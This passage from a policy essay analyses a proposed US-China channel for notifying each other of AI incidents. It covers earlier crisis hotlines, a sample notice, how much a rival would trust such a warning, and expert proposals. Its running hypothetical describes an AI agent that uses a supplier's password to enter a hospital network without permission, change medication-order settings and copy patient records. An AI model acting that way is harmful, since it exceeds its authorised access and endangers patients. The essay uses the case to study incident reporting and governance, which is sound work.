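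The understanding limits what armed forces may do with AI, whereas the channel is for telling another government about an incident. Either could exist without the other. Bessent spoke of "major military actions" but did not explain in his account what makes an action major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, commanders under pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations. Even with a detailed rule about this, a hospital would still need some other way to learn that an agent was in its network.

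### Why rivals can agree to notify each other

A notification channel requires few concessions from a government that guards its sovereignty. If an American company's AI agent damaged a Chinese hospital, the US government would decide whether and when to notify China, and what to tell it. Chinese inspectors would not enter the company's offices. China would have the same discretion in the reverse case. In September the two governments agreed on a way to volunteer and request information, but did not publicly accept a duty to provide it.

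The channel is compatible with what each government has said about outside control. Trump opposes "globalist regulation", but a channel between two governments creates no authority above either of them. China's commerce ministry said that the September trade talks, which included the first AI dialogue, followed the principles of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation". Mutual respect and peaceful coexistence echo the Five Principles, which also include non-interference. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Chinese government evidently sees no contradiction between non-interference and talking with its main rival about AI incidents.

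This freedom is also the channel's main weakness, because either government can stay silent without breaking a promise. Disputes over interference could still arise after a message is sent, for instance if Chinese officials asked why the American developer's safeguards had failed.

### The record of earlier crisis lines

The United States and China set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for several days. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet and landed on the island of Hainan, the US ambassador spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would talk to him. The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own line in 2008. When the United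 States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The most serious break followed a dispute over non-interference. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. The Chinese foreign ministry accused her of gross interference in China's internal affairs. China cancelled talks between senior commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on several civilian matters, including climate change. Regular military contacts resumed only after Xi met President Biden in November 2023.

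The Chinese government cut contacts to punish what it saw as interference over Taiwan, without claiming that a collision at sea would be its internal affair. An AI channel could close for the same kind of reason, even if neither government objected to sharing incident reports. This is probably the most realistic way for non-interference to stop a warning between the two countries.

A 2015 agreement on cybercrime shows that detailed wording doesn't keep talks going. Presidents Obama and Xi promised timely responses to requests for information about malicious cyber activity, and planned ministerial talks twice a year and a hotline for problems with these requests. That was far more specific than anything in the 2026 statements, but the regular talks lapsed after 2017 as relations worsened. The AI dialogue that began in Geneva in May 2024 did not last long either. The planned second round did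 not go ahead after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai.

Military contacts were stronger in late 2026. Global Times (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that officers later met in Shanghai under the agreement on safety at sea, one of the contacts China had broken off in 2022. In September the two armed forces had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists this agreement separately from the AI channel. If a military AI system caused an incident, it would be unclear which of the two channels the responsible government should use, and that government could exploit the confusion to use neither.

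### One notification, from Washington to Beijing

Suppose the hospital in state B is in Chengdu and the agent's operator is in California. The agent has used a supplier's password to get in, as in the original case. The company calls a federal agency at dawn, Chinese time. A minimal message from the US government to China might read:

> An AI agent operated by a company in the United States entered the network of a hospital in Chengdu without permission at 2.10 a.m. Beijing time today. It changed settings on the server that handles medication orders and copied patient records. The company switched the agent off at 5.40 a.m. We do not yet know whether it left any software behind. Please check by hand all medication orders since 2.10 a.m. and change the supplier's passwords. We have found no sign that anyone told the agent to enter the network. The agent's name and version, the address of the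 server it used and a telephone number follow. We will send an update within 12 hours.

This answers all six questions that responders ask, at least provisionally. It leaves out how the developer trained the model, which safeguards failed, the agent's written reasoning, the complete logs and how American officials learned of the intrusion. The last omission would matter more if an intelligence agency had found the intrusion before the company did. The hospital can start checking prescriptions without any of this information.

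Chinese officials could check much of the message against the hospital's own records, including the times, the server address and the changed settings, but not the sentence about intent. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that the two powers could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. An American spy agency that had broken into the hospital would have good reason to blame a faulty commercial agent, and its message could look exactly like the one above.

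A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a spy has little reason to reveal an undiscovered operation. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials initially think an accident and a spying operation equally likely. They also expect the United States to report half of all unnoticed accidents, but to present an unnoticed spying operation as an accident only 2 per cent of the time. After an early warning, they should put the chance of an accident at about 96 per cent (0.5 divided by 0.52).

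Suppose instead that the message arrives after the hospital has raised the alarm. The officials expect such a message after 90 per cent of accidents, but also after 60 per cent of spying operations, since the spies now need an excuse. Their estimate of the chance of an accident therefore rises only to 60 per cent. If they had started at 10 per cent, the early warning would raise their estimate to about 74 per cent, and the late one only to 14 per cent. An early warning is therefore still useful when distrust is deep, and it becomes more important.

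The requests in the message also affect whether the recipient will trust it. The hospital can check orders by hand and change passwords without giving the sender any access. If the message had asked the hospital to install an American repair program, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a second intrusion.

An honest sender can also be wrong, as OpenAI was in its first email to Services Australia. The promise of an update within 12 hours is therefore essential, because the recipient could take an unexpected correction as a sign that the first message was a lie.

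### What each side would be reluctant to reveal

If a Chinese company's agent had entered a hospital in Ohio, China's government would have a further reason to hesitate, because American agencies already accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. According to Tsinghua CISS, a debate over such copying escalated in Washington after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Bessent has also been the main American voice on the incident channel.

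A Chinese notice that named the company and its model could therefore lead the United States to add the company to a sanctions list, and detailed logs could give investigators evidence of copying. China might leave out the name, although the hospital in Ohio would need it to look for the same agent elsewhere. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to use notices as evidence in trade or sanctions cases, but the United States would find it hard to keep that promise if a notice confirmed what its agencies already suspected.

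Trade disputes could also damage the channel directly. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue began within the trade talks, either government could be tempted to suspend both.

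Military secrecy is a different obstacle. If an army had been testing the agent, even a short notice would reveal that the army had such a system and had lost track of it. Neither September sentence excludes military incidents, but the nuclear powers refused to accept a duty to report weapons accidents, which suggests that both governments would want to exclude military incidents.

The affected country also has information to protect. If Chinese officials replied that they had already found the agent, or asked basic questions, they would reveal how strong or weak their monitoring of hospitals is. A warning about a weakness in widely used software would also show the recipient's intelligence agencies how to break into systems elsewhere. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted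 would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

### Proposals for the channel

Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the main questions were who would be at each end of the channel and whether the text defined an incident. He asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

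| Trigger | The hospital in Chengdu | A stolen model | A market crash caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Covered | Not covered if people stole it | Not covered |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Covered if the outage is serious | Covered only after someone uses the model to do harm | Covered |
| A threat to national security (earlier talks) | Doubtful for a single hospital | Probably covered | Covered if the crash is large enough |

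Triolo's trigger seems the most useful for an early warning, because officials could apply it before they knew how much harm the agent had done. But it would produce many messages about agents that had only opened the wrong page, so the governments would need a threshold. Triolo acknowledged this, and added that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. He suggested dedicating technical staff to the channel, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

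Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would distinguish accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The hospital case fits neither category well, because the agent was a finished product and nobody had ordered an attack. She also suggests that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders, which is easier to apply to this case. An incident at a hospital pharmacy would not normally need a president's attention and would probably be handled faster without it.

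Lee and Hedlin focus on the domestic reforms each government needs before it has incident information to share. They want binding tests for frontier models in the United States, with outside auditors chosen and paid by an industry body or a government agency instead of the company under audit. In China, the internet regulator could decide what companies must report, technical institutes could develop the tests, and the commerce ministry would keep control of technology exports. These reforms would take much longer than exchanging telephone numbers, which the governments can do first because an American company can already report an incident voluntarily.

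Chinese experts have made similarly modest proposals. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, one scholar at Tsinghua CISS considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends technical exchanges on safety tests, talks on terminology, a way to communicate about incidents, and joint or parallel exercises. Parallel exercises would suit two governments that distrust each other, because each could work through the same invented incident at home and share only the messages it would have sent. They might find that one side would have called within an hour and the other would have waited for a minister's approval.

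Several American analysts doubt that the channel will lead to much more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Chan called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic short-term aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The channel can work even if all three are right, because the two countries don't need an arms control treaty to warn each other about an incident at a hospital.

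### What would count as success

For the experts VOA interviewed, a first exchange at the November talks about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would have been enough to show that both were serious about keeping the channel open. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for "a habit of talking". Regular test messages would help build that habit, but the test of the UN's cyber directory shows that even these can go unanswered.

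A more demanding standard would require one country to warn the other about a real incident before the other has discovered it, and somebody in the affected country to act on the warning and reply. The incident could be small. An American message about an AI agent in one Chinese clinic would be better evidence that the channel works than a statement at a summit, especially if the two governments were arguing about chips that week. A later correction to that message would be better still, because it would show that officials could admit a mistake to a rival without losing the channel.

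Outsiders might never hear of such a success, since both governments would probably keep the messages confidential. The governments could still publish how many messages they sent each year and how long replies typically took, without revealing anything about any model. A count of zero would be ambiguous, but if one government refused in writing to answer a question because it concerned an internal affair, that would be fairly clear evidence that non-interference was the obstacle.
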